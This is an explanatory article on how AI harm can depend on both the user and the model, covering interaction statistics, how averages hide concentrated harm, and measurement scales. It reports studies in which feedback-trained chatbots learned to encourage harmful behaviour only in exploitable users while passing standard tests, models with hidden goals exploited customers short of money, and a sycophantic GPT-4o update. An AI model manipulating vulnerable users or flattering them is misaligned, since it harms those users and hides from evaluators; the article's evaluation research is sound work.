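# Detecting harms that depend on both the user and the AI model

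## What a person-by-model interaction is

A person-by-model interaction occurs when the difference in harm between two artificial intelligence (AI) models varies from person to person. These are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude that many people now consult about money, health and private troubles. Developers and outside researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of how a model behaves, and commonly report one average score per model. That average is enough when the worse of two models is worse for everybody by the same amount, but it can mislead when the harm depends on who is using the model. Statisticians already have terms for this case, most of them developed in medicine and psychology.

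### A difference of differences

Suppose researchers give each person one of two chatbots for a month and then score the harm that person suffered, from 0 (none) to 100 (severe). They also sort the users into a vulnerable group, say people with a history of psychosis, and everyone else. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Mean harm score | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
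| Vulnerable users | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Other users | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Vulnerable minus other | 20 | 36 | 16 |

A main effect is the difference that one factor makes when averaged over the other. If the two groups are equally large, model B averages 32 and model A averages 20, so the main effect of the model is 12 points. Vulnerable users average 40 over the two models and other users average 12, so the main effect of vulnerability is 28 points. The interaction, shown in the bottom right corner, is the difference between two differences. Switching from A to B adds 20 points for vulnerable users and 4 for other users, so the interaction is 16 points. Subtracting along the bottom row instead (36 minus 20) gives the same answer.

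The main effect of the model depends on the mix of users. If vulnerable people make up a tenth of the population instead of half, the main effect falls from 12 to 5.6 points, while the interaction stays at 16.

The same arithmetic works for risks. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write the interaction as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where the two subscripts record whether each of two factors is present. Their example is lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The sum comes to 2.99 percentage points, or about three cases per hundred people beyond what the two separate effects add up to. (Dividing risks instead of subtracting them can change the verdict, so researchers have to state their scale.)

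In the invented table, model B is worse for both groups. If other users had scored 6 with model B instead of 14, B would have been better for them and A better for vulnerable users. Statisticians call this reversal a crossover, or qualitative, interaction. VanderWeele and Knol cite a breast cancer trial in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better on the treatment without tamoxifen, while all other groups did better on the treatment with it. Crossovers matter most for decisions because no single choice is best for every group.

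### The outcome under each model

Statisticians define these quantities exactly using potential outcomes. Y(A) is the harm a given person would suffer after using model A, and Y(B) is the harm the same person would suffer after using model B. The effect on that person of getting B instead of A is Y(B) − Y(A), and a person-by-model interaction exists whenever this difference varies from person to person. Nobody can observe the difference because each person experiences only one of the two outcomes, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) stress in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, so researchers have to use averages instead.

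The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(B) − Y(A) over the whole population, written E[Y(B) − Y(A)]. The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean among people who share traits x, written E[Y(B) − Y(A) | x]. In the table, 20 and 4 are conditional effects. The average effect is 12 or 5.6, depending on the share of users who are vulnerable.

A trait-by-model interaction is the part of the variation between people that follows a measured trait, which may not account for all of it. If vulnerable users suffer an average of 20 points more harm with model B, every one of them could suffer 20 points more, or half could suffer 40 points more and the other half no more. Bi and colleagues describe the conditional effect as the finest average that measured traits can support, but people with identical recorded traits may still differ in ways that this average does not show.

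Assigning someone a model also specifies the treatment less precisely than assigning them a pill. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) deals with treatments that an algorithm generates for each person, such as a pitch that is more emotional for one customer and more concrete for another. Y(B) therefore has to mean the harm that follows from a person's access to model B and whatever text B produces for them.

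Researchers can estimate such effects from data if three conditions hold. First, the harm recorded for each person must be the harm they would experience with the model they actually used. Second, among people with the same recorded traits, which model a person uses must be unrelated to how they would fare with each model. Random assignment ensures this. Third, every kind of user must have some chance of using each model, a condition that fails if, for example, one of the two apps bars minors.

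### Telling a difference from noise

People's scores vary for many reasons besides the model. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's mean. The standard error measures how far the mean of a sample typically lands from the true mean, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this arithmetic for AI evaluations, where the units are usually test questions, and it works the same way when the units are people.

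If each of the four cells in the table holds 100 people and scores have a standard deviation of 20, each cell mean has a standard error of 20/√100, or 2. The squares of independent standard errors add, so the difference between models among vulnerable users, which is calculated from two cell means, has a standard error of about 2.8, and the interaction, which is calculated from all four, has a standard error of 4.

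A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the interaction, that is 16 ± 7.8, or roughly 8 to 24. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the interval excludes zero, meaning that if there were no true difference, chance would produce one this large less than one time in twenty. Significance depends on the standard error as well as the size of the difference. In Miller's made-up comparison of two models, a gap of 2.5 points on one mathematics test is significant with a standard error of 0.7, but a gap of 2.7 points on another is not significant with a standard error of 1.7.

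Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The study just described has about 98% power to detect a true interaction of 16 points, but only about 52% power to detect one of 8 points. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against an 8-point interaction.

### Patterns that resemble an interaction

Vulnerable people may fare worse whichever model they use. If they scored 30 with both models and other users scored 10 with both, vulnerability would matter a great deal but the choice of model would not matter. Clinical researchers distinguish between moderators and predictors. A moderator is a trait, measured before treatment, that identifies on whom and under what circumstances treatments have different effects (Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues, *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*).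 A predictor, in the usage that *A systematic review of predictors and moderators of treatment response* takes from Kraemer, is associated with better or worse outcomes regardless of the treatment. The terms are easy to confuse because statisticians use "predictive" for subgroups defined by a moderator and "prognostic" for those defined by a predictor.

Results from real AI models can show the same ambiguity. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used another language model as a judge to rate how safe each answer was. Without any information about the user, the judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The drop was similar for all three models and both topics,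 which is evidence for a main effect of vulnerability and gives little sign of a trait-by-model interaction. Kempermann and colleagues describe vulnerability as a moderator, but in their study it moderates the gap between ratings made with and without the user's profile. They did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

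In the opposite case, a model is equally worse for everyone. If B added 10 points of harm to vulnerable and other users alike, the interaction would be zero and the average effect would apply to both groups. A third pattern can arise when users choose their model. If lonely people prefer model B, its users will look worse off than model A's even when the two models do identical harm.

### What randomising the model can and cannot show

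When models are assigned at random, which model people get doesn't depend on who they are. If a randomised trial finds that model B does more harm than model A to lonely participants but not to the others, then, chance aside, the effect of the model differs between those groups. This doesn't show that loneliness causes the difference, because loneliness wasn't assigned at random. Lonely participants may also sleep badly, drink more or have less money.

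VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates the two claims by counting interventions. Effect modification involves one intervention, here on the model, and compares its effect in groups as they already are:

E[Y(B) − Y(A) | lonely] differs from E[Y(B) − Y(A) | not lonely].

Causal interaction involves two. Write Y(B, lonely) for the harm a person would suffer if researchers could both assign model B and make that person lonely. The claim is then:

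E[Y(B, lonely) − Y(A, lonely)] differs from E[Y(B, not lonely) − Y(A, not lonely)].

VanderWeele gives the example of a randomised drug trial in which the drug's effect on blood pressure varies with hair colour, because hair colour happens to be associated with a genotype that alters the response. Knowing a patient's hair colour would help a doctor decide whom to treat, but dyeing the patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. VanderWeele and Knol describe a more realistic case, a housing programme for homeless adults that might prevent more hospital stays among people with part-time work. Work could be a proxy for better mental health, in which case finding jobs for the other participants might not increase the programme's effect.

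A study can also miss a real interaction. VanderWeele imagines a weight-loss drug for children that works better when combined with exercise. In his example, children who eat a lot of sugar are more energetic and exercise more, but the sugar also adds weight. These two influences could cancel, so a trial might find the same drug effect in active and inactive children even though exercise changes how well the drug works. Similarly, finding the same result across different levels of a trait does not prove that the trait plays no part.

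How much this matters depends on how the finding will be used. A company deciding which users should get a warning, or a different model, needs to know only which users the effect is larger for. Researchers need the causal version to claim that relieving loneliness would remove the extra harm. *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017) shows how to estimate it when only the treatment was random. Researchers estimate how much the trait changes the outcome within each treatment group, adjusting for other characteristics, and subtract one estimate from the other. The method assumes that the adjustment covers everything that influences both the trait and the outcome, the same assumption that makes ordinary observational research fragile.

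### How an interaction arises

A person-by-model interaction can arise because a chatbot may respond differently to different people, depending on what they say, how they write or what it has stored about them. Suppose two people ask model B whether they can stop taking an antidepressant. One writes in calm, formal prose and gets advice to see a doctor first. The other writes in a rush, insisting that the pills are poison, and gets a reply that agrees. With model A, both are advised to see a doctor. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests with the user's apparent identity, and other work that found more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English.

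An interaction can also arise when a model gives everyone the same answer, because that answer may harm some people more than others. Suppose model B suggests a two-day fast to anyone who asks about losing weight, and model A suggests smaller portions. Most people who follow B's suggestion will be hungry for a weekend, but someone recovering from anorexia may relapse. Kempermann and colleagues' first experiment isolates this kind of susceptibility, since the questions contained no personal details for the models to adapt to. Their second experiment added up to five facts about the user to each question. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, so adapting to the person can also reduce harm. A gap of about a point remained between the informed and the uninformed judge.

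The remaining route is exposure. Imagine that model B ends every reply with a question and model A does not, and that each hour of late-night chatting reduces any user's sleep by the same amount. A person with a family at home closes the app after ten minutes. A recently widowed man keeps talking to model B until three in the morning. He loses more sleep only because he chats for longer, and no single message would look alarming. Kraemer and colleagues would call time spent with a model a mediator, a variable that helps explain how a treatment has its effect. It is not a moderator, because it comes after assignment and the model influences it.

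Several routes can operate at once, and each needs a different test. Researchers can detect differing answers by presenting a model with different users and comparing its responses. Differing susceptibility doesn't show in the text, so detecting it requires a judge who knows the user's circumstances or a measurement of the actual person. Researchers can observe differing exposure only when people are free to continue or stop using the model.

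### Cronbach and the universal user

Psychologists encountered this problem long before chatbots existed. In his 1957 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Lee Cronbach complained that the field had split in two. Experimenters compared treatments and dismissed variation between individuals as "error variance", while correlational psychologists, who built aptitude tests, studied that variation and ignored treatments. Cronbach wanted a joint science of aptitude-treatment interactions, and argued that giving everybody the treatment with the best average result is rarely the best decision.

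In one of Cronbach's examples, Wolfgang Böhm showed some children in Vienna a sound film and gave matched children the soundtrack to read. Average comprehension hardly differed between the groups, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text, so a child's ability mattered far more with the film. Cronbach also warned that a test which predicts success under every treatment is a poor guide to choosing between treatments. Likewise, a general vulnerability score that predicted harm equally well with every chatbot would be a poor guide to choosing between chatbots.

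Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI evaluation. They argue that most tests look at single replies instead of long exchanges, measure what a model produces instead of what happens to the person, and treat all users as one "universal" user. Researchers or paid crowdworkers typically write the prompts, and the resulting score is taken to apply to everyone. The paper critiques methods and does not estimate how common or how large person-by-model interactions are. Its point about design still holds, because a test with only one kind of user fills in a single row of the table and leaves no other row to compare it with.

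## How an average score can hide concentrated harm

An average weights each group of users by its size, so it barely changes when a model becomes much worse for a small group. If the model also becomes slightly better for everybody else, the average can even improve.

### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and that all users send the same number of requests. Model A gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, whoever sends them. Model B gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests from other users and to 20% of requests from vulnerable users. (These figures are hypothetical.) B's average rate is

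0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.49% + 0.40% = 0.89%.

| Harmful answers per million requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| To other users (980,000 requests) | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| To vulnerable users (20,000 requests) | 200 | 4,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,900 |

Model B ranks as safer than model A on average, yet a vulnerable user is twenty times as likely to get a harmful answer from B as from A. Vulnerable users send 2% of the requests but receive 45% of B's harmful answers. Switching from A to B lowers the overall rate of harmful answers by 0.11 percentage points (the main effect), but the effect of switching differs by 19.5 points between vulnerable users and everyone else (the interaction). This is called a crossover interaction because B is better for most users and worse for the vulnerable ones.

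B has the lower average until its rate among vulnerable users passes 25.5%. The ranking is more sensitive to the mix of users. B's average exceeds A's once vulnerable people make up more than about 2.6% of users, and in an app where they make up 10%, B averages 2.45% compared with A's 1%.

A test set may contain no requests from vulnerable users. On such a set, B scores 0.5%, half of A's rate. Adding similar prompts would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong conclusion that B is safer.

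Drawing prompts in proportion to real use is of limited help. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 prompts from vulnerable users. B would typically answer four of those harmfully, along with about five of the other 980. Its total of nine harmful answers would not look unusual next to A's ten. Each average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, nearly three times the gap between the models.

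Evaluators who had recorded which prompts came from vulnerable users could calculate the rate of harmful answers for those users separately. Four harmful answers out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 42%, so the evaluators would have reason for alarm but couldn't tell how bad the problem is. About 7% of the time, B would give at most one harmful answer in the 20, and the evaluators might see no problem.

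### Training that produces the pattern

The incentives in one experiment accidentally produced this kind of model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from simulated users, which are language models instructed to play people. After each round of conversations, training shifted the chatbot towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up, and then the next round began.

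In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs, violence or theft. Williams and colleagues split these users into two groups. Exploitable users, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The other users, whose notes implied independence, gave sounder feedback. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes no longer described the exploitable users as gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

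A chatbot has an incentive to encourage only the exploitable few, because they approve of being encouraged and the majority does not. To get approval from both groups, it has to tell them apart.

Williams and colleagues then ran standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for toxic language. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model. Like the sample with no vulnerable users, the test prompts lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training even improved the benchmark scores, but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting.

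The experiment involved no real users, and its main model was small even for 2024, although harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce concentrated harm, but it doesn't estimate how often commercial models have this problem.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later clarified when the harm concentrates. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and other members vote on the answer.

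When training did not reveal each user's goal, the model became more lenient with everybody. For each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, it cleared 3 to 4 points more of the posters the forum had judged at fault. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The share of at-fault posters cleared rose by 11 points among those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request. When training did reveal each user's goal, the model mostly limited its leniency to validation-seekers, as in the earlier study. It cleared them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with at-fault posters who had other goals.

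The same mixture of users can therefore produce mainly a main effect or mainly an interaction, depending on what the model can infer about each user. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard sycophancy and empathy tests missed the across-the-board shift, even though that harm was not confined to a small group and diluted by averaging. A benchmark can also miss harm because it measures the wrong thing, so unchanged scores are poor evidence that harm is concentrated.

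A related dispute concerns chatbots trained to sound caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that such training raised error rates on safety-critical tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points without lowering performance on standard benchmarks. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that training in a neutral tone also made models less reliable, so they attribute the decline to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. Their objection is about the cause of the errors, so it gives no reason to trust benchmarks that did not detect them.

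### Differences between current models

The most direct evidence that recent models differ in whom they target comes from simulated customer service. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise recommend. In one scenario, an airline customer must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and the airline wants the assistant to promote the voucher.

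Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" (the vulnerable version) or "Money is not an issue for me right now" (the control). Two other language models judged whether each reply used that sentence to argue for the company's option or to pressure the customer into taking it. Jiang and colleagues calculated how much the hidden goal raised the rate of such replies for the vulnerable version, and subtracted the rise for the control. The result is a difference of differences, like the interaction in the worked example.

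For customers short of money, the figure was +21.6 percentage points in the newest Gemini model tested and averaged +10.4 across the nine open models. It was −6.7 in GPT-5.4-mini, which exploited customers' statements less when they revealed a money problem. In the open models, customers who said they did not understand the product fared slightly better than their controls (−3.4), so a model that exploits one weakness may not exploit another.

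A simple measure of pushiness would have missed this. GPT-5.4-mini followed the company's instruction in 31% of replies, which looks bad, but it did not single out people with money worries. The study covers single replies to invented customers, so it cannot show whether anyone would have taken the voucher. The two judges also agreed less about whether a reply was exploitative than about whether it pushed the company's option.

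### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

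OpenAI writes that its offline evaluations before release "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, which compared users of the new version with users of the old one on aggregate measures such as ratings and usage. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. No pre-release test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluations and A/B results were good.

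OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit all of them. Two percent of those users would be 10 million people. But neither statement reports whether some users fared worse than others, so the episode is evidence that aggregate tests can miss harmful behaviour, but not that the harm depended on both the user and the model. Breaking down the A/B test by type of user might not have revealed such a difference, because people harmed by flattery may still give it a thumbs-up.

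### One answer, several readers

Averages can also hide harm when every user receives the same text. An example is the drop from about 5 to 3 out of 7 that Kempermann and colleagues found for highly vulnerable users.

The researchers took common questions about health and money from Reddit and had a language model condense them into short, general ones, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. They then asked professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advising to invent profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including income, debt, health, family and education. The three models being tested answered the questions without seeing the profiles, and OpenAI's o3 model judged each answer both with and without a profile.

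GPT-5's financial advice shows how averaging can hide harm. The uninformed judge gave it 5.0. The informed judge gave it 5.8 for low-vulnerability clients, 4.9 for medium and 3.2 for high. With the three levels weighted equally, the informed average is 4.6, only 0.4 points below the uninformed score, although the score for the most vulnerable clients is 1.8 points below it. If those clients made up only 2% of users, their scores would barely affect the average.

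In one case, the client was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. When asked how to lose weight without a gym, the model recommended a calorie deficit and weekly weighing, and mentioned disordered eating only at the end. This advice is sensible for many adults but could trigger a relapse in this client.

Another case is less convincing. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance, and the model suggested putting it in a savings account while the worker decided. Kempermann and colleagues count this as harmful because the debt costs more than the savings would earn, but in the same answer the model also told the worker to pay off high-interest debt.

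The lack of formal validation against human ratings matters because of disagreements like this. The informed judge's instructions also let it score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the general rules implied, and low-vulnerability users one point higher, so part of the two-point drop may come from the instructions.

The second experiment, which added facts about the user to each question, depended on what people would disclose. For each topic, 100 regular users of language models ranked 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and 10 professionals ranked the same facts by their importance for safe advice. The two rankings largely overlapped, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five facts on health topics and 3.75 on financial ones.

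With the five facts that professionals thought most important, the gap between the two judges on financial advice for highly vulnerable clients shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9, depending on the model. For Claude's health advice, it shrank only from 2.2 to 1.4. The users who ranked the facts were predicting what they would reveal, and may reveal less or more in a real conversation.

### The argument against averages and its best objection

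Some models may harm certain users far more than others. A group's contribution to the average is its share of users multiplied by its rate of harm, so a small group adds little even if its rate is high. Developers use averages to decide what to release, but a slight improvement for most people does not automatically make up for serious harm to a few. If these claims are true, developers who rely on the average will sometimes release a model they should have rejected.

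The multiplication is indisputable. Studies of what models write, including that of Jiang and colleagues, reasonably support the claim about uneven harm, but there is much less evidence from what happens to real people. The GPT-4o update is a documented case of a release decision that rested heavily on aggregate results. The last step is a value judgement, and it is the one a defender of averages will reject.

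Such a defender can argue that the average is the right number because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the total expected harm. In the worked example, choosing A over B would spare vulnerable users 3,800 harmful answers per million requests but give 4,900 more to other people, who matter too. Someone who did not know which group they would belong to would also face a lower risk with B.

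This is a serious objection, but it treats every harmful answer as equally bad. Losing $500 to bad financial advice may be a nuisance for most people but may cause someone without savings to lose their home. In the example, if a harmful answer does at least 1.3 times as much damage to a vulnerable user as to anyone else, A causes less total harm than B. A defender of averages can accept this point by averaging the damage instead of counting answers.

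The objection also assumes that the test prompts represent the people who will use the model. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sycophancy changes with the wording of a request, warns that tests with a single neutral prompt may underestimate the risk, because real users often express confidence, distress or a desire for validation. The mix of users can also change after release. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. In the example, a rise in vulnerable users from 2% to 3% would make B worse on average.

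Even if severity is equal and the sample is perfect, the distribution of harm may still matter. If each request carries an independent risk, a vulnerable user who sends ten requests to B has an 89% chance of at least one harmful answer, compared with 10% for the same user with A and 5% for other users with B. Many people would find it unfair to put so much of the risk on so few users, even if total harm were lower, but others would disagree, and experiments can't settle which view is right.

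But even someone who cares only about total harm has a reason to look at the groups separately. A company that could reliably recognise vulnerable users could give them model A and everyone else model B, which would reduce the average to 0.51%, compared with 1% and 0.89% for the models used alone. Evaluators couldn't discover this option from those two averages.

### Reporting more than the average

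Evaluators can report results by subgroup, give the score of the worst-off group, or average over the worst part of the distribution. The table applies these measures to the worked example, assuming the evaluators know the true rates.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all requests | 1% | 0.89% | B |
| Average with no vulnerable users in the test | 1% | 0.5% | B |
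| Rate among vulnerable users | 1% | 20% | A |
| Rate in the worst-off group | 1% | 20% | A |
| Average risk of the 5% of users most at risk | 1% | 8.3% | A |
| Harmful share of the worst 5% of answers | 20% | 17.8% | B |

Subgroup scores are the easiest to interpret. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested 12 health chatbots in 1,200 conversations each and breaks down the results by the patient's personality, revealing a pattern that a single score per chatbot would have concealed. Chatbots built on Qwen3 models had the worst conversational quality with anxious patients, while most of the others did worst with terse or confused patients.

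Scores for small groups are noisier than the overall average. With 1,000 proportionally drawn prompts, B's average has a standard error of about 0.3 points, but the standard error of its rate among the 20 vulnerable users is about 9 points. Each further trait splits the sample again, so a group such as lonely teenagers with money problems may contain two or three people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes how to estimate all the groups together in one statistical model, and reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This method gains precision by relying on a common pattern across groups, so it may understate the harm to a group that doesn't fit the pattern.

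A worst-group score condenses the breakdown into one number and ensures that small groups count, but a group can score worst purely by chance. Suppose model A harms everyone at the same 1% rate, and evaluators sort 1,000 prompts into 20 groups of 50. There is about an 85% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 4% or more.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects all the common summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. Sampling noise makes each of them too large on average, and small groups make it worse. For the variance between groups, the size of the error is known exactly:

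expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups.

Subtracting the last term removes the error from the estimate, but confidence intervals need a further correction. The usual method resamples the data many times, which adds a second layer of noise. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, the usual 95% intervals never included the true value of zero. Intervals corrected for both layers included it more than 99% of the time. In US census data, how often a classifier correctly identified high earners seemed to differ significantly across racial and age groups, but the corrected intervals included a difference of zero.

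Evaluators can also average only the worst results, say the worst 5%, which doesn't require dividing the results into groups. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) did this for 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using other language models to score the harm. They argue that the tail reveals failures hidden by the mean. However, the tail average and the mean ranked the models identically except for one swap between neighbours. The paper's example of a changed decision involves two models that rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

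The tail estimates were also less precise in absolute terms, since each one uses only about 45 prompts. For the worst-scoring model, Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval ran from 2.0 to 2.3 for the mean and from 6.9 to 10.2 for the tail. The tail scores still separated 44 of the 55 possible pairs of models, but most of the information they provided was already in the mean.

SHARP ranks prompts, and a model's worst prompts need not come from the same kind of person. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance drops by a third on HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations, even though leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. That drop shows that the models are unreliable, but it doesn't identify which patients, if any, are affected more than others.

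The last two rows of the table show the effect of this choice. The 5% of users most at risk from B include all the vulnerable ones, so averaging over those users reveals the concentrated harm. But evaluators who see only one answer per user, marked harmful or harmless, do not know any user's underlying risk. They can only average over the worst 5% of answers, which will include every harmful answer from either model. That average is 20 times the overall average for each model, so B looks safer again.

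To rank users by risk, evaluators need to know how likely each one is to get a harmful answer, and estimating that takes many answers to the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer answers. It creates unsafe versions of a model that produce harmful answers more often, samples from those, and reweights the results to reflect how rarely the original model would have written them. Estimates for requests from many different users could reveal a high-risk minority that nobody had labelled in advance, provided the requests contain the cues the model responds to.

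## Why the answer depends on how harm is measured

Suppose, again with invented figures, that switching from model A to model B raises the risk of harm from 1% to 3% among ordinary users and from 10% to 20% among vulnerable users. If evaluators subtract the risks, the switch looks worse for vulnerable users, whose risk rises by 10 percentage points rather than 2, but if they divide them, it looks worse for ordinary users, whose risk triples rather than doubles.

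| | Ordinary users | Vulnerable users | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with A | 1% | 10% | |
| Risk with B | 3% | 20% | |
| Risk difference (B minus A) | 2 points | 10 points | Vulnerable |
| Risk ratio (B divided by A) | 3 | 2 | Ordinary |
| Odds ratio | 3.06 | 2.25 | Ordinary |

Odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds with B divided by the odds with A.

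The earlier examples used the additive interaction, which here is 10 − 2 = 8 points. The multiplicative interaction is the ratio for vulnerable users divided by the ratio for other users, which is 2/3 = 0.67 for risks and 2.25/3.06 = 0.73 for odds. A value of 1 means no interaction, and a value below 1 means that B's relative effect is smaller among vulnerable users.

Either interaction can also be zero. If B's risk among vulnerable users were 12%, B would add 2 points in both groups, and there would be no additive interaction. If it were 30%, B would triple the risk in both groups, and there would be no multiplicative interaction. Between those values, the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors affect the outcome and there is no interaction on one of these scales, there must be one on the other.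 Readers who see "an interaction" reported without a scale therefore learn little more than that both the model and the user affect the risk.

### Which scale answers which question

The additive scale measures harm by the number of people affected. Moving 1,000 vulnerable users from B back to A would prevent 100 cases of harm, while moving 1,000 ordinary users would prevent 20. A company that could move only 1,000 people should start with the vulnerable ones, even though their risk ratio is lower. In VanderWeele and Knol's lung cancer data, asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers and by 4.7 among smokers, but removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

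Finding no interaction on the ratio scale can be falsely reassuring. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a blood clot by about the same factor whether or not a woman carries the factor V Leiden mutation. But carriers start with about seven times the risk, so the pill causes many more clots per woman among them. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote the STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for observational studies, which describes a consensus that the additive scale is better suited to public health and clinical decisions.

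Ratios are more useful for questions about how harm arises. Suppose harm occurs only when a model gives bad advice and the user acts on it. Model B gives bad advice three times as often as model A, and vulnerable users are ten times as likely as others to act on it. If the risk of harm with A is 1% for other users and 10% for vulnerable users, the risks with B are 3% and 30%. The additive interaction is 18 percentage points, even though B gives bad advice to both groups at the same rate and vulnerable users are equally likely to act on bad advice from either model. VanderWeele and Knol use a similar two-stage account of cancer to show that we cannot tell from an additive interaction whether two causes influence each other.

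Ratios may also carry over better to populations with a different baseline risk. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 medical meta-analyses, which found that risk differences varied significantly between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses and odds ratios in 35%. They caution that this gap may only reflect the tests' lower power to detect variation in ratios.

*Issues With Interactions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) shows that the right scale can depend on the decision. In its simulated company, mentoring cuts the probability of quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. Mentoring on-site staff therefore prevents more resignations now. But if a pandemic has temporarily raised quitting on site, remote staff may be the better target once the pandemic ends, because mentoring reduces their underlying inclination to quit by more.

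In practice, software often makes the choice. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, fits

log[p/(1 − p)] = γ₀ + γ₁B + γ₂V + γ₃BV,

where p is the risk, B is 1 for users of model B and V is 1 for vulnerable users. The interaction coefficient γ₃ is the logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios, here log 0.73 = −0.31. An analyst who read only this coefficient would conclude that B matters less for vulnerable users. (The case-only estimate, which uses records only of people who came to harm, is multiplicative too.) VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% examined interactions but only one reported an additive measure.

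Some methodologists distrust additive results for yes-or-no outcomes. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues simulated data from a logistic model with no interaction, then fitted a straight-line model to the probabilities (*Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, 2022). With two traits x and z, the expansion of the logistic curve contains the term −⅛b₀b₁b₂xz, where b₁ and b₂ are the two main effects and b₀ is zero when the outcome affects half of people. When the outcome is rarer or more common than that, this term appears as an interaction in the straight-line model, and it is more likely to be statistically significant in larger samples.

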